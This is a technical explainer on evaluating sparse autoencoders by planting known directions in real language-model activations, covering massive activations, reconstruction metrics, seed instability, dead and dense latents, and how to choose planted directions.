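# Testing Sparse Autoencoders by Planting Known Directions in Real Language-Model Activations

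## What it means to plant known directions in real activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to split each state into a few recurring components. Researchers hope these components match properties of text that the language model represents, such as a passage being in French or a sentence mentioning a dog. Nobody has a list of those properties, so nobody can check an SAE's components against it. Planting known directions partly solves this problem. An experimenter adds artificial components of known form and timing to real internal states from a language model, then checks whether an SAE finds them.

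### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, an activation has 768 numbers. Most SAE work uses activations from the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads and adds its own result to. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that residual-stream activations contain accumulated information, while the output of one component inside a layer shows only what that component contributes. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million learned directions on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They used the residual stream halfway up the model partly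 because it has fewer dimensions than the MLP (multilayer perceptron, the part of each layer that processes every token separately), so training takes less compute.

A feature is a property of the input that researchers take the model to represent. The usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, gives each feature its own direction in activation space. An activation x is then roughly a weighted sum:

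x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Each w is the direction of one feature, and each f is that feature's strength on the current token. Most strengths are zero on any given token because most properties are absent from any one piece of text.

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably represents far more properties than that. It can do so by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, then measuring the activation along the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1. Setting the negative readings to zero recovers the strengths of all three features exactly, even though the space has only two dimensions.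 But if all three features are active at equal strength, they cancel to zero, and no method can distinguish that activation from one with no active features, so superposition works to the extent that few features are active together.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE attempts to run the weighted sum backwards, from the activation to the directions and strengths. It has an encoder, which computes a strength for each of its units (the latents), and a decoder, which holds one direction per latent and adds the directions up again. In the widely used TopK version, which Delisle and Tan (2026) write out in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the two steps come to this:

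z = TopK( ReLU( W(x − c) + e ) )

x̂ = c + Dz

The encoder first subtracts c, an offset that starts at the average activation. Each row of W then produces a reading for one latent, and e shifts that reading up or down. ReLU replaces negative readings with zero. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, so at most k latents are active on any token. The columns of D are the decoder directions, each of length 1, and together they form the SAE's dictionary. The reconstruction is x̂.

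Training adjusts W, D and the offsets to reduce the reconstruction loss, the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over many tokens. For GPT-2, Delisle and Tan used 3,072 latents, k = 64, five million activations and 20,000 training steps. Instead of a TopK step, older SAEs add an L1 penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the latent strengths, which drives most of them to zero.

The loss depends on how closely x̂ matches x, and the SAE can use at most k active latents to reconstruct x. Researchers hope that minimizing this loss will also make the decoder directions match the model's features, but the loss does not include the true feature directions.

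### Why real activations have no answer key

It is hard to check whether an SAE has recovered the true feature directions, because a recorded activation gives only the weighted sum, not the directions and weights that produced it. In a toy network, the feature directions are explicit parameters that anyone can inspect. Shi and colleagues stress that researchers have to estimate them in a trained language model, and the SAE is itself one of the methods of estimation.

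Indirect scores are not a very good substitute for knowing the true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) ran SAEs on transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with random, untrained weights, and got standard quality scores broadly similar to those for trained transformers. Good reconstruction can also mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that three SAE designs accounted for roughly 70% of the variance in artificial data with known features, but recovered almost none of those features.

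That last result was possible only because the data were fully synthetic. The experimenter writes down a list of directions, decides at random which are active on each sample, adds them up and trains an SAE on the sums, so every true direction is known. But the experimenter also invents the number of features, how often each one fires and which ones fire together. For this reason, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call *SynthSAEBench*, their large benchmark of this kind, a lower-bound test. An SAE that fails on data built to satisfy the assumptions is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing shows only that the SAE can recover features from that generator, and extending the conclusion to a language model would require knowledge of the model's own features that nobody has.

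### The 2022 interim report

The difficulty dates from the first experiments of this kind on language models. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, 2022), an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture, began with toy data. Its features were 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, twice as many as can all be at right angles to each other in that space. On average, 5 features were active in each sample, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Some features were active more often than others, and the data included correlations between features.

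An SAE with an L1 penalty recovered almost the entire list of true directions. To measure recovery, the team found the most similar learned direction for each true one, using the cosine of the angle between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle), and averaged the similarities. Recovery was good for penalties from about 0.03 to 0.3. It was also good when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than the true list. The team had half expected the SAE to learn wrong directions that still reconstructed the data well.

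They then trained a six-layer transformer language model with 31 million parameters and recorded activations inside its MLPs. They had no list to compare against here, so they relied on three indirect signs that had pointed to good settings on the toy data: how many latents were dead (never fired), how the two parts of the loss responded to the penalty, and how well dictionaries of different sizes agreed with one another. None of these behaved as they had on the toy data. Even the largest dictionaries, with about 100,000 latents, had no dead latents, the loss showed no clear optimum, and similarity between dictionaries never rose above roughly 0.4.

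The interim report listed seven possible reasons. Two concerned the SAEs, which might have been too small or not fully converged. The other five concerned the toy data. Real activations might contain background noise that the toy data lacked, or a real feature might span a range of directions instead of just one. The toy data might have had too little superposition, or unrealistic firing rates and correlations. And MLP activations are mostly positive, while the toy directions pointed every way.

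In early 2023 Sharkey and colleagues presented a short follow-up, *Minor sparse coding update*. They raised the number of true features in the toy data to eight per dimension and changed how firing rates fell off from common features to rare ones. They also shrank the language model from 256 residual dimensions to 16. The plots for the toy data and the language model now looked much more alike, and Sharkey later wrote that the original language-model SAEs were probably undertrained. That may well be right, but because the toy data and the language model had both changed, the closer match doesn't show how much of the earlier gap came from poor training and how much from unrealistic data.

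A few known directions in the language-model activations would have helped. If the SAEs had also missed those, but found them after longer training, the natural explanation would have been undertraining. If they had found them from the start, the toy data would have seemed the more likely problem.

### The hybrid test

A hybrid testbed supplies such directions. For each token the experimenter computes

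x′ = x + Σⱼ bⱼaⱼuⱼ

where x is the real activation and each uⱼ is a planted direction, a vector of length 1. The variable bⱼ is 1 on tokens where planted feature j is active and 0 elsewhere, and aⱼ is its magnitude when active. The SAE receives x′ and nothing else. The experimenter keeps x, the directions, the magnitudes and the record of which planted feature was active where.

A planted feature is the product of an on/off variable, a magnitude and a unit direction, the same formula that fully synthetic generators use, including the one in Korznikov and colleagues. The formula also fits the linear representation hypothesis. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) gives the algebra for steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's output. If an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, adding a combination of those directions changes the weights. On this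 view, a planted feature is one more term in the sum. If uⱼ coincides with a direction the model already uses, planting it only increases the strength of an existing feature.

The word "plant" also has a looser use. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes planting 512 concepts, but in synthetic models rather than in real activations. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) comes closer to a hybrid test because it takes its directions from an SAE trained on one of Google's Gemma models, but it builds every activation from those directions alone. In a hybrid test, the background x has to come from a real model.

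A three-dimensional example with invented numbers illustrates what the test reveals. The planted direction is u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the magnitude is 5, so each firing adds (3, 4, 0). The last two columns give the reading along u before and after planting, found by multiplying the activation and u coordinate by coordinate and adding the products.

| Token | Real activation x | Planted feature | Result x′ | x along u | x′ along u |
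|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1, 3) | on | (5, 3, 3) | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| B | (4, 2, −1) | off | (4, 2, −1) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| C | (−3, −1, 2) | on | (0, 3, 2) | −2.6 | 2.4 |

The experimenter knows that the planted direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and that it is present on A and C with magnitude 5. A latent matches the planted feature if it has that decoder direction and is active on A and C but not on B.

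Measuring along u is not enough to detect the planted feature, because the background also contributes to the reading. The reading is 4.0 for token B, which lacks the feature, and 2.4 for token C, which has it, so no cut-off along u sorts the three tokens correctly. An encoder that reads along (0.6, 0.8, 1) gets 8.4, 3.0 and 4.4 for A, B and C, and a cut-off at 3.7 separates A and C from B. After subtracting the cut-off, the latent's strengths are 4.7, 0 and 0.7, while the true magnitudes are 5, 0 and 5. An SAE can therefore find a planted feature's direction and the tokens where it occurs but still get its strength on one token badly wrong, so scoring has to treat direction, occurrence and strength separately.

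Planting a direction doesn't reveal which features make up the real part of each activation. Subtracting the planted vector from token A recovers (2, −1, 3) exactly, but that vector has many possible decompositions. It could be the sum of three features with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and strengths 2, 1 and 3, or of two features, one along (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) with strength 3 and the other along (0, 0, 1) with strength 1. The vector alone doesn't determine which is right. The 4.0 on token B is just as ambiguous, because the model might have a feature of its own close to u, or several unrelated features might add up to that value. If a latent along u fires on B, it counts as a false alarm under the answer key, even though it may be responding to something the model really represents.

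Anyone building such a test has to choose the model, layer and text that supply the background, then the directions to plant and their magnitudes. The on/off variables can be set at random or depend on something in the text. The vectors can be added to stored activations, or to the running model so that they affect later layers. The SAE can be newly trained or an existing one. Finally, the test needs a scoring method that works even though nobody can label the background.

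## What the real activations contribute as background

Real activations have several properties that fully synthetic data usually lack: very large values on a few tokens, a constant offset, signals present on most tokens, features that tend to occur together, and a remainder that SAEs fail to reconstruct. Any of these can hide a planted direction, distort what an SAE learns about it, or produce a latent that appears to match it by accident. Nearly all the measurements of these properties come from studies that planted nothing in real activations, so the effects on a planted direction have to be calculated.

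### Massive values and PC1

In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta, the numbers in an activation have a median magnitude of about 0.2 and a maximum of about 2,600. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found at most four of these extremely large values among the roughly 40,000 numbers that represent a short text. They always appear in the same two coordinates, and only on the first token and the first period or line break. In GPT-2 they appear only on the first token.

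These values hardly depend on the text, and the model evidently relies on them as constants. Replacing the four very large values with their averages changed LLaMA2-7B's mean accuracy on a set of standard tasks from 68.95% to 68.94%, while setting them to zero cut it to 36.75%.

Massive activations are also hard to avoid by choosing a different layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found in several models that one or two early blocks write them into the residual stream and a few late blocks cancel them. (Each layer has two blocks, one for attention and one for the MLP.) In Llama 2 7B, they last from block 4 to block 62 of 64. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that they emerge abruptly in a single layer and then keep a stable direction. Their origin is less settled. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*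 (2026) reports that an assumption behind one recent explanation roughly holds in only one of six models.

The stable direction matters most for a testbed, because huge values along one direction dominate the variance even if they are rare. Suppose 1% of tokens have a value of 3,000 along some direction and the rest have 0. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 3,000² = 89,100. If the remaining variance totals 5,000, this direction accounts for about 95% of the total and is the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most.

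Delisle and Tan measured PC1 in ten models: GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, two of Llama 3.1, two of Gemma 2, and Qwen-2.5-7B. They recorded middle-layer activations on Wikipedia text and trained TopK SAEs, again with k = 64 and with four latents per dimension. PC1's share of the variance, which they write as w₁, ranged from about 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen.

A randomly chosen planted direction is almost perpendicular to PC1, but PC1 still accounts, on average, for the same share of the background variance along that direction as it does of the total variance, which is about 97% in GPT-2. Nearly all of PC1's contribution comes from first tokens. The strength ratio divides by the background's standard deviation along the planted direction, so its denominator can mostly reflect a few tokens on which the planted feature seldom fires.

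### Variance explained and content variance

The usual measure of an SAE's reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the average squared error divided by the total variance. A dominant PC1 makes the reconstruction look much better than it is. Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 "content variance" and calculate the distortion as follows.

Let e = x − x̂ be the reconstruction error. Split it into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths add up:

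‖e‖² = ‖e_PC1‖² + ‖e_content‖²

Call the total variance V. PC1 holds w₁V of it and the content holds (1 − w₁)V. Each part has its own FVU, which is its average squared error divided by its own variance. The average squared error along PC1 is therefore w₁V × FVU_PC1, and the average squared error in the content is (1 − w₁)V × FVU_content. Adding the two and dividing by V gives

FVU_total = w₁ FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) FVU_content

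SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, since an error there would be very expensive. In these experiments it accounted for less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping that term leaves

FVU_content / FVU_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁)

The measured ratios agreed with this approximation to within 0.2%. These are the figures for five of the models on text outside the training set:

| Model | PC1 share (w₁) | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
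|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 30.6 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 31.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 891.5 |

The Qwen SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33% of the content. They have the best total FVU of the five but the worst content FVU.

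Missing a planted feature would barely change total FVU. Suppose the background has a variance of 1,000, of which 970 lies along PC1, and a planted feature of magnitude 5 appears on 1% of tokens, at a right angle to PC1. The feature adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 25 ≈ 0.25 to the variance. An SAE that misses it completely has a total FVU about 0.00025 higher and a content FVU about 0.008 higher. Content FVU is more than 30 times as sensitive, but other differences between two training runs could still hide a change that small.

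### Different seeds, different latents

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points (seeds) do not learn the same dictionary. Delisle and Tan counted a latent as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in the other SAE. They ranked latents by how much worse the language model predicted text when they set that latent to zero in the reconstruction. In GPT-2, the most important latents were less reproducible than random ones. An average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of a random 50.

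PC1 causes this because a TopK SAE can reconstruct a signal along a single direction in infinitely many ways. Suppose an activation is 1,000v, where v is the PC1 direction. One latent pointing along v can reconstruct it with strength 1,000. Two latents pointing along 0.6v + 0.8s and 0.6v − 0.8s, where s is any direction at a right angle to v, can also reconstruct it. With each at strength of about 833, their v parts add up to 1,000 and their s parts cancel. The error is zero in both cases, and TopK limits only the number of active latents, so the loss is the same. Training with another seed can produce a different s, at a right angle to this one, and the two dictionaries' latents then have a cosine of only 0.36.

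The example also explains why such latents seem important. Removing one of the pair removes only half of the v part, but it leaves the other latent's s part, of size 667, uncancelled. In GPT-2, Qwen and two of the Pythia models, removing just the parts outside PC1 did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole latents.

Only 38 to 106 latents per model, about 1% of the active dictionary, had some alignment with PC1. On tokens with massive values, though, they made up about 63 of the 64 active latents in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, which leaves roughly one place for a planted feature. Such tokens are 1.4% of the total in GPT-2, so a feature planted at random would lose few of its firings this way, but one planted on the first token of every passage might lose nearly all of them. Qwen is a harder case because the PC1-aligned latents also take up about 27 of the 64 places on ordinary tokens.

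A planted feature could also split like PC1 does. Delisle and Tan's proof covers any isolated signal along one direction, and a planted vector much larger than the rest of its activation is close to that case. An SAE might then reconstruct the vector perfectly even though no single latent matches it. This seems less likely at moderate strengths, because using two places for one feature leaves fewer for the rest of the activation.

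Part of the instability comes from the SAE's design. Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK loss penalizes the two-latent solution more heavily because, in the example, its strengths sum to 1,667 instead of 1,000. With the strongest penalty tested on GPT-2, the shared portion of the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while reconstruction and sparsity changed by less than 1%. In a comparison across eight models, SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty shared 95–100% of their top 50.

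The other remedy, which Delisle and Tan call bypass, is to remove PC1 from the activations before training and add it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, bypass raised top-50 sharing from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Content FVU fell in every model tested, by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the others. The Qwen SAE also degraded the model's predictions 44% less when its reconstructions replaced the real activations.

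Even with bypass, the proportion of all active latents shared across seeds stayed between 44% and 68%, so the dictionary as a whole was not reproducible. One seed could therefore recover a planted feature that another misses. A test needs to use several seeds and compare planted and unplanted runs that start from the same seed.

### Constant offsets and dead latents

Massive values appear on only a few tokens, but another kind of outlier is a coordinate that is large on every token and hardly varies. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) links this second kind to dead latents. Sparse autoencoders trained with identical settings had almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

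The cause is present before training begins. A latent's reading on an activation x splits into two parts:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The term w·μ, where w is the latent's encoder direction and μ is the average activation, is the same for every token. Suppose one coordinate is always near 1,000 and the others vary by about 1. If a latent has a weight of −0.01 on that coordinate, the coordinate adds about −10 to its input on every token. The other coordinates can hardly ever raise the total above zero, so the latent almost never fires or receives a training signal. With a weight of +0.01, the coordinate adds about +10 instead, and the latent fires on almost every token.

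Simon and colleagues measure the offset by γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ holds the standard deviation of each coordinate. With random initial weights, the expected share of latents whose reading is negative on every token is Φ(−C/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 tokens. This share is about 0.001% at γ = 1 and 30% at γ = 8, and it approaches 50% as γ grows. More latents die in TopK SAEs, because those with modest positive readings also die if they are never among the k largest. With 8,192 latents and k = 64, the share of dead latents can reach 99.2%.

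Across 454 model-layer combinations from language, vision, protein and genomic models, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of always-negative latents and 0.89 with the share that never made the top k. Subtracting the mean, or starting the SAE's offset at the center of the data, removed this kind of death in every model tested.

One experiment in the study bears directly on planted directions, because it used fully synthetic data in which the true directions were known. At γ = 40, SAEs without centering reached an average best cosine of 0.38 with the true directions, and centering raised it to 0.97. The features were identical in both cases, so a constant offset alone made most of them look unrecoverable. The team could train SAEs with no dead latents on the language models in the study, so this danger is small for a language-model testbed. It still makes sense to compute γ and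 count the dead latents before attributing a missed planted feature to the SAE.

### Frequent and correlated features

Real activations also contain signals that are nearly always on, as Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) show in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. To test whether these dense latents were accidents of training, they removed the space they spanned from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE, which learned very few dense latents. Removing the space spanned by an equal number of sparse latents had no such effect, so the dense signals seem to be part of the background.

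Some dense latents track a token's position in the sentence or the passage. Others separate content words, such as nouns and verbs, from function words, or promote next tokens that begin with a certain letter. The team could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. They often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions along a single line, and one such pair reconstructs most of PC1.

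A dense latent can seem to detect a planted feature just because it fires often. If it fires on half of all tokens, it also fires on about half of the tokens where a randomly timed feature is present, without responding to that feature. The problem is worse when the timing depends on the text. For example, a feature planted on every noun would coincide with any dense latent that already fires on content words. Only the latent's decoder direction, or its false alarms on tokens without the planted feature, would show that it isn't detecting the feature.

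Correlation between features causes a different error, in which the SAE finds the planted feature but learns a tilted direction for it. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes this problem for narrow SAEs, which have too few latents to give every feature its own. Suppose the planted vector is 5u, and half of the tokens that receive it also contain a background feature 3v that is rare elsewhere, with v perpendicular to u. If the SAE has one latent for these tokens and gives it a constant strength, the least-squares solution is the average over the tokens, 5u + 1.5v, which has a cosine of 0.96 with u. If v is present every time, the cosine falls to 0.86.

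An SAE with a separate latent for v does not need to make this compromise. The tilt also does not arise when the planted feature fires independently of the background, because v is then just as common on the other tokens and the SAE's offset absorbs its average. Planting v at random tokens therefore removes one of the difficulties that real features pose.

### The part that SAEs do not reconstruct

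Even a very wide SAE leaves some of each activation unexplained. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that this remainder has considerable structure, which makes it harder for a synthetic generator to imitate than random noise.

They ran released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each, skipping the first 200 tokens, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. That gave about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these to predict the SAE's error from the activation, and tested the predictions on the rest. The regressions explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length and 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector. Larger and smaller SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens.

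The linearly predictable part of the error shrank as SAEs grew wider, which suggests that it contains features the smaller SAEs had not learned. In the middle layers, at a fixed sparsity, the remaining, nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the fitted trend levels off at 18.6% of variance unexplained as width increases, and the nonlinear part is about 12.2%. SAEs trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well than SAEs trained on the linear part (an FVU of 0.59 against 0.54), and their latents were about five percentage points less interpretable.

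A planted feature is linear by construction, so it should be among the features that wider SAEs eventually learn. But it shares its tokens with the hard remainder. Because the same tokens are consistently difficult, a planted feature that fires mostly on them could look harder to recover than an identical one that fires elsewhere. An experimenter could check for this by recording the unplanted SAE's error on every token.

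### Preparing the background

All of these properties depend on how the experimenter selects and transforms the activations. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 explained 10% of the variance after the first layer, 91–93% from the fourth to the eighth, 45% after the eleventh and 6% after the final normalization. Using an early or very late layer therefore avoids most of the PC1 problem. But researchers usually train SAEs on middle layers, and a test on other layers would provide little evidence about the middle ones. The last layers also have other peculiarities, such as the rise in the number of dense latents just before the output in Gemma 2 2B.

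Dropping the first token of each passage is the simplest repair, and it works very well in some models and hardly at all in others:

| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share, first token dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Dropping the special marker tokens as well reduced PC1's share to 14.9% in Gemma-2-2B. Llama's good result depends on the marker that normally opens its input. Without that marker, PC1's share was still 91% after dropping the first token. Excluding these tokens makes the test only modestly less realistic, since several released SAE collections exclude such tokens too, but the test can no longer cover features that occur at the start of a text.

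A more general filter removes every activation whose length exceeds some multiple of the median. For Qwen Scope, Alibaba's released SAEs, such a cutoff removed about 0.8% of activations at early and middle layers and lowered the ratio of content FVU to total FVU from 92–220 to about 1.03. An SAE trained on filtered activations is valid only for the kind of token it was trained on. When Delisle and Tan trained on filtered GPT-2 activations and tested on all tokens, total FVU was 3.5, far worse than always guessing the average activation, which scores 1.

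Centering has almost no downside because it shifts every activation by the same vector. This leaves the planted directions and magnitudes intact, and the experimenter can add the mean back afterwards.

Normalizing each activation to the same length changes the planted magnitudes. After scaling to unit length, a planted vector of length 5 shrinks to about 0.1 if the original activation had length 50, but to about 0.0017 if it had length 3,000. A feature planted at constant strength therefore reaches the SAE at a strength that depends on the token. Planting after normalizing avoids this, but the planted vector is then no longer a fixed addition to the model's own activations. Normalizing also may not improve reconstruction. In Delisle and Tan's runs, scaling to unit length made GPT-2's content FVU slightly worse, and a variant that also subtracts the average across coordinates raised Qwen's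 from 0.32 to 0.47.

Whitening rescales the principal components so that all have about the same variance. It reduced Qwen's content FVU by 39.4%, and Simon and colleagues found that it revived latents in models where a few directions hold nearly all the variance and centering alone was not enough. But whitening changes the angles between directions, so the experimenter has to transform the answer key in the same way, or convert the learned directions back before comparing them. For example, the planted directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) are at right angles. If the background's variance is 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, whitening divides the first coordinate by 10. The directions become (0.06, 0.8) and (0.08, −0.6), which are almost opposite (cosine −0.98). Whitening also changes the problem the SAE has to solve, because the weakest background directions now count as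 much as the strongest.

Removing PC1 changes much less. A random planted direction in 768 dimensions loses on average 1/768 of its squared length, and the remainder has a cosine of about 0.999 with the original. In Pythia-160M, removing PC1 alone raised top-50 sharing from 4% to 86%, and removing up to 50 components brought little or no further gain. However, the test can no longer be used to study features that lie along PC1, and it no longer includes the competition for active latents that occurs in an ordinary SAE on tokens with massive values.

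The model needs PC1 to predict text well. When Delisle and Tan fixed PC1 at its average, the prediction loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73 for GPT-2 and from 2.58 to 8.44 for Qwen, while removing a random direction from Qwen left the loss at 2.59. An experimenter who removes PC1 must therefore restore it before passing the planted activations to later layers. This isn't necessary when working only with stored activations, and it takes little compute to train one SAE on the centered activations and another with PC1 removed, using the same planted features in both. If only the second SAE recovers a feature, PC1 prevented the first from recovering it.

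## Choosing the planted directions and their strength

Every planted feature needs a direction and a magnitude. The closer the direction is to features the model already has, the harder it is to tell whether a matching latent comes from the planting. The magnitude determines how far the feature stands out from the background, which is hard to express as a single number because the background varies unevenly.

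### Random directions

The simplest method is to draw d numbers from a normal distribution and divide the vector by its length, which makes every direction equally likely. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used random unit vectors for its 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started from them for the 16,384 features in their benchmark.

Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036 (1/√768), but the nearest of many will have a higher one. In the 768-dimensional benchmark, the cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbor averages about 0.15, ignoring sign. This overlap grows very slowly with the number of features and shrinks with more dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that it would stay below 0.1 even for ten trillion random directions in 6,000 dimensions. By the same formula, if GPT-2 had a billion features,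 the one nearest to a random planted direction would have a cosine of about 0.22 with it.

That estimate holds even if the model's own features aren't random, because the planted direction is. If the model's features are clustered, a close match is even less likely. A latent with a cosine of 0.9 to a random planted direction therefore almost certainly exists because of the planting, an inference that is less clear for directions from any of the other sources.

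Random directions are not very realistic, though. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pushed activations at layer 6 along various directions and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. Random directions had less effect than SAE decoder directions, and less than directions drawn to match the covariance of real activations (how their coordinates vary together). Training an SAE on stored activations doesn't use the model's predictions, so this insensitivity doesn't affect it. But the result suggests that the features GPT-2 uses lie mostly where its activations vary more, and a feature planted where they vary less may be easier to find than a real one.

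Low overlap also doesn't guarantee that an SAE will give the planted feature its own latent. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives the example of a "labrador" feature that is never active without a "dog" feature. It shows that an optimal dictionary with a "dog" latent must then mix some of the "labrador" direction into that latent, even if the two directions are at right angles. Under the same theory, an optimal dictionary can leave out a feature if it varies widely enough while the dictionary's latents are off. So planting a random direction keeps overlap low, but it still matters when the planted feature is active.

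A small refinement is to make each random direction orthogonal to PC1 by subtracting its PC1 component and rescaling the rest to length 1. This avoids a minor hazard, since latents partly aligned with PC1 mostly arise by chance from the random seed. In GPT-2, about one random direction in 180 has a squared cosine with PC1 of at least 0.01, the level at which Delisle and Tan began to find such latents. The refinement barely changes the directions but greatly changes their measured strength.

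### Directions drawn from the background's covariance

To plant features along directions in which real activations vary, an experimenter can draw random vectors with the same covariance as the background and scale each to length 1. If the first principal component (PC1) is dominant, the experimenter has to remove it before drawing, because otherwise many of the vectors will point close to it. In GPT-2, about 86% of draws made without this step would have a cosine above 0.7 with PC1, so most of the planted directions would be nearly the same line.

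The remaining draws tend to lie along directions with higher variance. Delisle and Tan found that the 64 principal components after PC1 account for about 46% of GPT-2's content variance. A covariance draw would have about the same share of its squared length in those 64 dimensions, while a random direction would have 8%. On average, the background variance along the draw would be at least 2.8 times as high as along a random direction.

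A direction drawn this way overlaps a little with many existing features, especially strong and frequent ones, but probably not much with any single one. It is still fairly identifiable, but the SAE has to separate it from more background activity than it would for a random direction, which makes it a harder and probably fairer test.

Matching the covariance may not be enough to make a direction behave like a real feature. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, moved layer-1 activations toward various targets in steps of 0.5 and recorded the step at which the final layer changed fastest. On average, this was step 41 for real targets and step 52 for random targets with matching mean and covariance. But each movement also led away from the starting activation. When Lee and Heimersheim instead used differences between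 two other activations, real and covariance-matched directions had almost the same effect. Their result is from another layer, but it suggests covariance accounts for most of what distinguishes a real difference from a random direction.

### Directions borrowed from a trained SAE

Another option is to reuse the decoder directions of an existing SAE. The example closest to a hybrid test is an experiment in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (August 2026). It took its directions from an SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 9 of Gemma-3-270M, where activations have 640 dimensions. It selected them greedily, keeping a direction only if its cosine with every direction already chosen was below 0.2. The paper describes this threshold as pragmatic because it left enough directions to work with. The experiment used the first 500, 1,500 or 2,500 selected directions.

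The background was still synthetic. Each activation was a sum of the borrowed directions, each present with probability 0.2 and magnitude 1. The team trained new SAEs with 20 to 10,000 latents on these sums, then checked whether the latents active for two features together were the same ones active for each feature alone. Wide enough SAEs mostly passed, and the worst results came at a width of about 200. Some very narrow SAEs also scored well, perhaps because they assigned many inputs to the same few latents. Because the activations were synthetic, the experiment illustrates how to borrow directions but doesn't measure how well an SAE recovers them from real activations.

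The selection rule also discards some of the realism that borrowing is meant to provide, because it removes families of closely related directions, which a real model may well have. Random directions would almost never form such families. Among 2,500 random directions in 640 dimensions, only about one pair would have an absolute cosine above 0.2.

Planting a borrowed direction back into the model it came from creates a more serious problem. If the SAE that supplied the direction identified a real feature, the background already contains it. Suppose the feature occurs naturally on 1% of tokens and the experimenter plants it on another 1%. A perfect latent fires on both groups, but half of its firings are scored as false alarms because the answer key includes only the planted tokens. The latent might also have appeared without any planting, so a matching direction alone isn't evidence that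 the tested SAE recovered the planted feature. Clearing the background of everything along u first would remove the natural feature, but it would also leave no background variation along u, making the planted feature unrealistically easy to read.

Directions borrowed from a trained SAE are also biased toward features that SAEs can already find, so a high recovery rate would reveal little about the features they tend to miss. This bias is limited, since fewer than half of the active latents in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs had a match in another run. An experimenter could plant directions that recur across runs separately from those that don't and compare the results.

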